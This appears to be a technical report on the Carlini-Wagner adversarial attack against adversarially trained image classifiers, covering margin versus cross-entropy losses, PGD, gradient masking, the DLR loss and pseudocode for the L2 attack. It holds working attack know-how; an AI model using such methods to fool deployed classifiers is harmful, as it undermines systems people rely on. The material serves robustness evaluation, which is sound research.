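# Carlini-Wagner attacks on adversarially trained networks: confidence, iterations and restarts

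## Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarially trained networks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. The input is usually an image and the model an image classifier. For example, a change too small for a person to notice can make the classifier label a ship as a frog. The Carlini-Wagner attack is one of the best-known methods for finding such changes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2016. Since then, researchers have tested proposed defences against it, or against other attacks that go by its name.

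Many tests of the Carlini-Wagner attack use adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs that an attack has already perturbed. Its success against these networks depends on a few settings. The confidence parameter, κ, sets how far past misclassification the attack must push the input. The number of iterations sets how long each run searches, and a restart is another run on the same input from a different starting point.

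### Classifiers, logits and distances

A classifier assigns an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, to one of $m$ classes. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities scaled to between 0 and 1. Papers on this topic often use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $n$ is 3,072.

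Just before its output the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier's answer, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the logits in order, so the same class also has the highest logit. To know whether the network has erred, it is therefore enough to look at the margin, the logit of the correct class $y$ minus the largest other logit:

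$$M(x) = Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i$$

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. The network misclassifies an input when the margin is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero.

"Slightly altered" also needs a measure. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual numbers, its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and its L∞ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. The usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every number in the image move by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. An image that changes every number by this much is about 1.74 from the original in L2. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1, but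 an L∞ distance about 32 times the limit. A result in one norm therefore does not carry over to the other, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception perfectly.

In most of this work, the attacker has white-box access, meaning knowledge of the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of any output with respect to the input to find which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. White-box access is often unrealistic, but Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, defend its use in testing because it measures the worst case.

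### Two attack problems

An attacker can ask for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where $p$ is 2 or ∞ and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. A method for this problem is a minimum-norm attack. It returns a distance for each input. Carlini and Wagner worked with a targeted version, which replaces $C(x+\delta) \neq y$ with $C(x+\delta) = t$ for one chosen wrong class $t$.

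The other problem sets a radius $\varepsilon$ in advance and accepts any error inside it:

$$\text{find } \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

A fixed-radius attack either succeeds or fails on each input, and the tester reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A stronger attack gives a lower robust accuracy.

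A perfect solution to the minimum-norm problem would also solve the fixed-radius problem at every radius, since robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and whose smallest successful perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$. Real attacks are imperfect and have limited time. A minimum-norm attack spends much of that time shrinking perturbations that already work, while a fixed-radius attack can use any perturbation up to length $\varepsilon$. A method can therefore be excellent at one problem and inefficient at the other. The mean distance from a minimum-norm attack also cannot be compared directly with robust accuracies, because an average does not show how many inputs have a successful perturbation within a given radius.

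### Why a weak attack flatters a network

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a network classifies every point in the allowed region correctly, but an attack tests only a few of those points. Finding an error proves that the network is not robust at that input, but an attack may miss errors that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is likewise an upper bound on the true smallest distance, and both bounds are useful only if the attack is strong.

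Defensive distillation is the standard example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker but the network is still vulnerable. This defence trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on 100% of the images. Distillation had made the logits so large that softmax returned almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The older gradient attacks therefore failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Wiyatno and colleagues report that several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 also turned out, shortly after acceptance, to rely on gradient masking.

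A single attack can overestimate a network's robustness. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 56.96% under a single-step attack, 49.12% under a 20-step attack, 47.51% under a 100-step attack and 48.19% under an attack labelled "C&W". Counting an input as safe only if it survived all of these attacks lowered the figure to 46.05%, so the attacks did not all fool the same images. AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), lowered it to 44.28%.

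The paper was written to test an add-on module for adversarially trained networks, and the choice of attack matters more here. The module appears to add 9.5 points of robust accuracy under the 100-step attack, about 4.1 under "C&W" and 3.0 under AutoAttack. It helps under all three, but the gain under the 100-step attack is about three times the gain under AutoAttack.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

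The multi-step attacks in that comparison are runs of projected gradient descent, or PGD, the workhorse among fixed-radius attacks. It needs a loss $L$, a number that rises as the network does worse on the input. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. For the L∞ norm the attack starts at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original input and repeats

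$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient at the current point $x^t$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves by the full step size $\alpha$. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, this is the best step under an L∞ limit, because the limit applies to each value separately and moving one less does not let another move more. The projection $\Pi$ then clips every value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original input, without a random start.

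Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one objective over the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the fixed-radius attack, with high loss as a proxy for error. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, holds the perturbed images fixed, and updates the parameters on them. A classical theorem justifies this update when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so the researchers relied on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

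On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Seven steps can move a pixel by up to 14 units, which is enough to reach either edge of its allowed range from the centre but not to cross the full 16-unit range. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The strength of the attack used in training was essential. Networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius resisted FGSM but had no robustness against PGD.

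Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient attacks too. But the conjecture is about the loss, whereas an attack succeeds when the margin changes sign. The loss usually rises as the margin shrinks, but not always, so an attack that optimizes the margin directly might succeed where PGD fails.

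### Three attacks under one name

Carlini and Wagner's paper presents separate attacks for different norms, of which the L2 attack is the best known. It minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is an objective based on the gap between two logits and the penalty constant $c$ weights $f$ against the size of the perturbation. The attack tries many values of $c$ and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

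Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack has the same goal but needs a different search. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so gradient descent on it tended to alternate between two pixels, reducing the change to one while increasing the change to the other. They therefore penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold over successive rounds.

The third attack came from Mądry and colleagues, who dropped the distance term and the constant $c$ and ran PGD on the objective $f$ within a fixed radius. They labelled this "CW" in their results. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* notes that $f$ can also be called the margin loss, and this report uses that name. From here on, "the original attack" means the 2016 minimum-norm attack in L2 unless the L∞ variant is specified, and "PGD with the margin loss" means the fixed-radius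 method.

| | Goal | Norm | Main settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | smallest perturbation | L2 | κ, $c$, steps, restarts | distance per input |
| L∞ variant of the original attack | smallest perturbation | L∞ | κ, $c$, steps, threshold schedule | distance per input |
| PGD with the margin loss | any error within ε | usually L∞ | ε, step size, steps, restarts, sometimes κ | robust accuracy |

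The original Carlini-Wagner attack takes far more computation than PGD with the margin loss. To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search over $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the margin loss for 30 steps on CIFAR-10. *AdvScan* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, gives the common opinion that the Carlini-Wagner attack can be more effective against defences than FGSM and PGD but requires far more computation. The claim about computation applies to the original attack, since PGD takes about as much computation per step with the margin loss as with cross-entropy.

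Some recent papers state clearly which attack they ran. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) specifies the L2 attack with κ = 0 and a search over the constant, and reports mean distances. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses the label "PGD-cw". Many others write only "CW" or "C&W", so the reader has to infer the attack from other details. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, cite the 2016 paper for "C&W" but run all their attacks in L∞ at radius 8/255, which suggests PGD with the margin loss. Gonçalves and colleagues run "C&W" for 30 steps under the L∞ norm, which appears to be the same attack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists "C&W" among attacks run "with default settings and random start", which could describe more than one of the three attacks. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial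 Learning Stronger* (2020) is the most confusing case, because its appendix gives the minimum-norm formula with its constant $c$ and then explains that the experiments used PGD with the margin loss, under the name "C&W∞".

This confusion matters because one attack's reputation has become attached to another. Carlini and Wagner proposed their attack as "a better baseline for evaluating candidate defenses" based on results against ordinary and distilled networks. Adversarial training with PGD came a year later, and in the first results on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, PGD was slightly weaker with the margin loss than with cross-entropy, leaving robust accuracy at 46.8% after 30 steps compared with 45.8% after 20. The ranking was reversed on a comparable but smaller network in *Robust Alignment*, where robust accuracy was 48.51% under "C&W" and 50.34% under 100-step PGD.

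The criterion for calling the Carlini-Wagner attack the strongest baseline against adversarially trained networks depends on the version of the attack. PGD with the margin loss is the strongest if it drives robust accuracy lower than other losses do with the same steps and restarts. The original attack is the strongest if no rival minimum-norm attack finds smaller perturbations with the same number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

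## The margin loss and how it differs from cross-entropy

Gradient attacks can't optimize misclassification directly, because the network's predicted class is constant over whole regions of inputs and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy instead, and Carlini and Wagner used a difference between two logits, the margin loss. PGD with the margin loss differs from ordinary PGD only in this choice, so any advantage it has must come from the loss function.

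### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner wanted an objective $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns the image to the target class $t$. They tested seven candidates in the original attack, using 1,000 MNIST instances and an ordinarily trained network. In the table, $F$ stands for probabilities, $Z$ for logits, and $(e)^+$ for the larger of $e$ and 0. The function $\mathrm{softplus}(e) = \log(1 + \exp(e))$ is a smooth version of $(e)^+$. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. The attack clipped pixels back to the valid range after every step.

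| | Formula | Random target class | Hardest target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy, plus a constant | 4.11 (100%) | 7.37 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 15.06 (74%) | 18.90 (53%) |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 15.84 (74%) | 24.01 (59%) |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 7.60 (71%) | 4.10 (35%) |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F_t - 2)$, as printed | 3.47 (100%) | 6.12 (100%) |
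| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 3.41 (100%) | 5.89 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.43 (100%) | 5.94 (100%) |

The low distance for $f_4$ in the last column is misleading, since it covers only the 35% of attacks that worked. The clearest comparison is between $f_2$ and $f_6$, which apply the same formula to probabilities and to logits, respectively. The attack always succeeded with logits, but with probabilities it failed on 26% of random targets and needed more than four times the distance on the others. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a fifth longer than those from $f_6$. The seven losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

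Carlini and Wagner adopted $f_6$ and added the confidence parameter κ, which moves the cut-off. PGD uses an untargeted version, which is simply minus the margin:

$$L_{\text{margin}}(x) = \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y = -M(x)$$

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor performance of $f_1$ and $f_4$ to the fixed penalty constant $c$. Each run of the original attack uses a single value of $c$, so the distance and $c \cdot f$ must stay roughly balanced throughout. They found that the target logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. For $f_1$, they measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger.

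With cross-entropy, a value of $c$ large enough to get the search moving is far too large near the decision boundary. There the attack moves in whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest and neglects the distance, so no single $c$ suits the whole search. A logit difference changes at a fairly steady rate, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

### The two gradients

Let $p_i$ be the probability the network gives class $i$, and $y$ the correct class. Writing out the softmax turns cross-entropy into

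$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -Z_y + \log \sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $Z_j$ is $p_j$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = -\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla_x Z_j = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x (Z_i - Z_y)$$

For the margin loss, let $k$ be the wrong class with the highest logit. Then

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla_x (Z_k - Z_y)$$

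An attack using cross-entropy raises the logit of every wrong class relative to the correct one, weighting each by its probability, while an attack using the margin loss raises only the highest wrong logit. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient sum to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. The margin-loss gradient has no such factor.

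The factor $1 - p_y$ matches the tiny gradients that Carlini and Wagner measured at the original image, but only for untargeted cross-entropy. The gradient of the targeted form, $-\log p_t$, has weights that add up to $1 - p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start and shrinks only after the network predicts the target class. The printed formula for $f_1$ doesn't show which form they used, because taken literally it would push the image away from the target.

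The printed formula for $f_5$ is also puzzling because it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If the intended formula was $-\log(2F_t)$, then $f_5$ is targeted cross-entropy minus a constant, and its mean distance of 3.47 is only 2% worse than that of $f_6$. The table is therefore strong evidence against objectives built on raw probabilities, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

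The argument about $c$ does not carry over to PGD at all. PGD has no distance term to balance, and under an L∞ limit it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x (Z_k - Z_y)$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is a positive multiple of the margin-loss gradient. The two gradients therefore have the same signs, and they become equal once the attacker divides each by its length, as PGD usually does under an L2 limit. From the same starting point, PGD takes identical steps with either loss. The choice of loss can matter only if there are at least three classes, or if rounding zeroes or distorts the cross-entropy gradient.

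Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rearrange the gradient in a way that shows how much the further classes matter. Number the classes by logit, highest first, for an input that the network still classifies correctly:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p_1)\nabla_x(Z_2 - Z_1) + (1 - p_1 - p_2)\nabla_x(Z_3 - Z_2) + \dots$$

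The first term is the margin direction and the rest is the deviation from it. If the network gives the runner-up nearly all the probability it assigns to wrong classes, the deviation is small unless the lower logits have much larger gradients.

With three or more classes, the best point under cross-entropy can also differ from the best point under the margin loss. When the network classifies an input correctly, the correct class has a probability of at least $1/m$, so cross-entropy is at most $\log m$. When the network is wrong, that probability is below one half, so cross-entropy is above $\log 2$. For ten classes, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore occur whether the network is right or wrong.

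*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which maximising cross-entropy misses an error. An attacker can reach two points in a ten-class problem. At the first, the correct class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. At the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. Only the second point is misclassified, but cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first and 0.71 at the second, so an attack that fully maximises cross-entropy returns the first point, which the network still classifies correctly.

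The largest margin loss in the allowed region is provably positive exactly when the region contains an adversarial example. The guarantee depends on finding that maximum, which gradient steps may fail to do.

### A three-class example

Take an input of two pixels, both at 0.5, and a network whose logits change linearly with the input. The logits are 5, 3 and 2.8, and class 1 is correct. The probabilities are 0.802, 0.109 and 0.089. The attack may change each pixel by up to 0.11 and starts from the original input with steps of that size. Suppose the gradients are

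$$\nabla_x(Z_2 - Z_1) = (10, -10), \qquad \nabla_x(Z_3 - Z_1) = (0, 15)$$

The margin loss follows class 2, the leading wrong class. It raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which takes $Z_2 - Z_1$ from −2 to +0.2, and the network errs. Cross-entropy mixes the two gradients:

$$0.109 \times (10, -10) + 0.089 \times (0, 15) \approx (1.09,\ 0.25)$$

Both gradient entries are positive, so the attack raises both pixels. The effects on class 2 cancel, the logit for class 3 rises to within 0.55 of the correct class's logit, and the network still classifies the input correctly. Further steps change nothing because the gradient still points out of the allowed region. Cross-entropy is higher at the point the margin loss found (0.81) than at this one (0.54), so in this example the maximum of cross-entropy is in the right place, but the search went to the wrong corner.

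Changing the gradients reverses the result. If they are $(5, -5)$ and $(0, 25)$, the margin loss still targets class 2, which stays at least 0.9 below the correct class. Cross-entropy again raises both pixels, which now puts class 3 0.55 above the correct class.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe a similar failure in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. In their example, which has a single input variable, PGD with the margin loss fails from half of the starting points because the leading wrong class there can never become the predicted class. Running PGD on each difference $Z_i - Z_y$ separately avoids this but requires one run per wrong class. In their experience, the margin loss and cross-entropy do about equally well on most networks, and the margin loss does slightly better on some.

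Suppose we keep the first pair of gradients and multiply all the logits by 10 and then by 100. The network's predicted class stays the same for every input.

| Logits | $1 - p_y$ | Cross-entropy gradient | Margin-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2.8 | 0.198 | (1.09, 0.25) | (10, −10) |
| 50, 30, 28 | $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $(2.1 \times 10^{-7}, -1.6 \times 10^{-7})$ | (100, −100) |
| 500, 300, 280 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | (0, 0) in single precision | (1000, −1000) |

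Multiplying the logits by ten changes the sign of the second entry of the cross-entropy gradient, so it now matches the sign of that entry in the margin loss gradient. The sign changes because the most likely wrong class's share of the total wrong-class probability rises from 55% to 88%. In exact arithmetic, an attack using cross-entropy would now find the adversarial example.

Computers usually run these calculations in 32-bit single precision, however, which rounds the correct class's probability, 0.9999999977, to exactly 1. A program that computes $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x Z_y$ plus the other terms then loses the part that pushes the correct logit down, and the remaining direction may be wrong. At a hundred times the scale, the wrong-class probabilities are too small for single precision and become zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the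 tester records the input as robust.

### Logits too large for the arithmetic

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, creates this situation on real networks. The softmax softens the probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$. Both networks train at the same high $T$, but at test time the defender sets the temperature back to 1. The second network has learned logits about $T$ times larger to make up for the division, and these now enter the softmax undivided.

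Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 482 on the network distilled with $T = 100$ and 5.8 on the undistilled network.

Two repairs show that L-BFGS, an older attack that minimises distance plus cross-entropy, failed for numerical reasons. Carlini and Wagner made it work again by replacing cross-entropy with the logit objective, and they point out that dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax would also restore its gradients. But the fast gradient sign method still failed after the same division, which they could not explain. Using logits is not enough by itself. An attack that chooses pixels by their effect on the logits failed because it weights changes in the logits of very unlikely classes as heavily as changes in those of likely ones.

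Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack still succeeded on every image, but distillation increased the size of the perturbations it needed. For a random target class, the mean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They judged that distillation added almost no value, which is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the distance on MNIST (the correlation was −0.05), although higher temperatures had consistently lowered an older attack's success rate in the original distillation work.

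Other defended networks have the same problem. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein warned in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that PGD with cross-entropy gets stuck when logits are large, and that gradients of logit differences avoid this. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they tested a published CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. PGD with cross-entropy left its robust accuracy at 78.94% whatever the step size, barely below its 81.30% accuracy on unperturbed images. With the margin loss, the best PGD setting lowered it to 40.21%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

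Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The accuracy measured under PGD changed markedly, although the network's decisions did not. Very small factors can also alter the attack, because they make all the class probabilities nearly equal. Cross-entropy then pushes the input towards the average of all the wrong classes, including those the network has no chance of predicting.

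An attacker can therefore keep cross-entropy and choose the scale. Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiply them by a factor $t^*$, which they recompute at every step. While the input is still correctly classified, the useful part of the gradient has size $s(1 - p_1)$, where $s$ is the overall scaling and $p_1$ is the top probability after scaling. This product is small when $s$ is small, and also when $s$ is large because $1 - p_1$ vanishes, so the best value lies in between. On the defence that Croce and Hein tested, 100 steps of PGD left robust accuracy at 79.12% with plain cross-entropy, 40.12% with the rescaled version and 40.07% with the margin loss, so nearly all of the margin loss's advantage on that network came from avoiding a numerical failure.

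### Scale and the DLR loss

The margin loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies its gradient by 100, as the table above shows. In the original attack this has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by 100, so the search over $c$ can compensate, but a fixed κ no longer represents the same relative margin because κ is in logit units. The factor doesn't affect PGD with sign steps unless it is so small that the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could therefore, in principle, mask gradients from the margin loss as well.

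Their answer is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss. Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ be the classes in order of their logits, highest first:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the margin and the denominator is also a difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number or adding the same constant to them doesn't change the loss. For example, the loss is −2/2.2, or about −0.91, for the logits 5, 3 and 2.8, and it is the same for 500, 300 and 280. It is between −1 and 0 when the network is correct and positive when the network is wrong. It requires at least three classes.

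AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a different denominator:

$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = -\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{\pi_1} - (Z_{\pi_3} + Z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

With the old denominator, a target class ranked third would make the numerator and denominator identical, so the loss would be constant at −1 and have zero gradient.

Dividing by a logit gap also changes the direction of the attack, since the gap depends on the input too. Suppose the correct class has logit 5 and the next two have 3 and 2.8. The derivative of the DLR loss is about +0.45 for the second logit, −0.04 for the correct one and −0.41 for the third, while the margin loss has +1, −1 and 0. Cross-entropy has a positive derivative for the third logit. When the second and third classes are close, the DLR gradient mostly separates their logits and does very little to lower the correct one.

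The small weight on the correct logit may be an advantage on some networks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the margin loss can fail when the slope of the correct logit is much steeper than that of its rival and points the other way. In its toy example, a classifier with two logits misclassifies the input only if the attacker moves it towards −2, but the correct logit's steep slope drives the attack to +2. Cross-entropy also fails here, because with two classes it takes the same steps.

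On CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD, they found that the full margin loss worked better than either of its two terms on a network with standard adversarial training. On four other defences, raising only the largest wrong logit fooled more images than the margin loss did. On one of these, adversarial interpolation training, Croce and Hein's best PGD runs left robust accuracy at 57.87% with the margin loss and 46.72% with the DLR loss. These results fit the imbalance explanation, though neither experiment shows that the weight on the correct logit is the cause.

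## How the original attack searches for the smallest perturbation

PGD with the margin loss takes only the loss from the original attack. The rest of the original attack is a search, which has to find a perturbation that fools the network and then make it as short as possible. Carlini and Wagner turned the requirement that the network predict the target class $t$ into a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

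$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa\right)$$

The function $f$ is the margin loss for a target class, with a floor at $-\kappa$. The main experiments used $\kappa = 0$, so $f$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest logit and stays at zero once the target's logit is the largest. After that, only the distance term has a gradient.

### What the penalty constant does

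A simplified network makes the role of $c$ easier to see. Suppose the target class is behind by $G$ logits, and each unit of L2 distance in the best direction closes the gap by $s$. The steady rate is a fair approximation, since target logits rise almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example. After a distance $d$, the objective is

$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(G - s d, \; 0)$$

While the gap is open, the slope of this function is $2d - cs$, so descent settles at $d = cs/2$ unless it reaches the decision boundary first, at $d = G/s$. It reaches the boundary only if $c$ is at least

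$$c^* = \frac{2G}{s^2}$$

If $G = 2$ and $s = 4$, the boundary is at a distance of 0.5 and the threshold $c^*$ is 0.25. With $c = 0.1$ the attack settles at a distance of 0.2, where the target class is still 1.2 logits behind, and more steps won't help. With $c = 0.25$ it reaches the boundary. Any larger $c$ also has its minimum at 0.5, because the logit term stops decreasing past the boundary.

In theory, then, a large $c$ does no harm, but when Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100, the perturbations grew longer above 1. The attack always succeeded in that range, but rarely below 0.1. They attribute the longer perturbations to greedy early steps. The direction that closes the logit gap fastest at the original image may not lead to the nearest point on the boundary. With $c = 10$ in the example above, the logit term pulls with a force of $cs = 40$,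 while the distance term pulls back with a force of only 1 even at the boundary, so the search mostly follows the logit gradient. With $c$ just above the threshold, the two forces nearly balance at the boundary, so the attack shortens the perturbation while still searching for a misclassification.

The attack therefore looks for the smallest $c$ that works. Carlini and Wagner found that the resulting perturbation was within 5% of optimal in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. "Optimal" here means the result with the best value of $c$, so the figures measure only the loss from choosing $c$ this way, not the gap between the attack's result and the true smallest perturbation, which was unknown.

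The threshold for $c$ varies from image to image and from network to network. It equals $2(d^*)^2/G$, where $d^* = G/s$ is the distance to the boundary. If a defence doubles this distance without changing the initial gap $G$, the attack needs a $c$ four times as large. A value that works well on an ordinary network may therefore be too small for an adversarially trained one, and the attack will fail on images where a larger $c$ would have succeeded.

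### Keeping the pixels valid

The optimiser also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of doing so. The attack can clip the pixels after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because the clipping changes the image behind the optimiser's back. It can instead clip inside the objective and let the underlying variable run free. A variable that has drifted well past the limit then has a zero gradient, and descent has no way to bring it back. The third way replaces each pixel with a new variable $w_i$:

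$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of $w_i$ gives a valid pixel, so an ordinary optimiser can work on $w$ without constraints.

The final L2 attack uses tanh, although it showed no real advantage in the experiments. For the logit objective and a random target class on MNIST, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective, and all three methods always succeeded.

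Tanh also makes very dark and very bright pixels harder to change. A small change in $w_i$ changes a pixel of value $p$ by $2p(1-p)$ times as much, which is half as much at mid-grey and almost nothing near 0 or 1. A pixel of exactly 0 would need an infinite $w_i$, so implementations first shrink the range of pixel values very slightly, and a black pixel starts at about $w_i = -7.6$.

The Adam optimiser partly makes up for this. It keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a variable with a tiny but consistent gradient still moves by roughly the full step size. At the usual step size of 0.01, a black pixel needs about 650 steps to reach 10% grey and is still practically black after 50. MNIST digits sit on a black background, so short runs can barely change most of the image. Carlini and Wagner also tried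 plain gradient descent and descent with momentum, which found equally good solutions but converged much more slowly than Adam.

### The algorithm

The pseudocode follows the code in Carlini (2016), *l2_attack.py*, with its default settings and without early stopping.

```
input: image x, target class t, confidence κ
c ← 0.001;  low ← 0;  high ← 10^10
best ← none;  best_dist ← infinity

repeat 9 times:                              # search over c
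    w ← arctanh(0.9999995 · (2x − 1))        # start at the original image
    reset Adam;  success ← false

    repeat 10,000 times:                     # inner run
        x' ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        gap ← (largest logit except t) − (logit of t)
        dist ← squared L2 distance from x to x'
        if gap ≤ −κ:
            success ← true
            if dist < best_dist:
                best ← x';  best_dist ← dist
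        loss ← dist + c · max(gap, −κ)
        w ← Adam step on loss, step size 0.01

    if success:
        high ← c
        c ← (low + high) / 2
    else:
        low ← c
        if high is still 10^10:  c ← 10 · c
        else:                    c ← (low + high) / 2

return best
```

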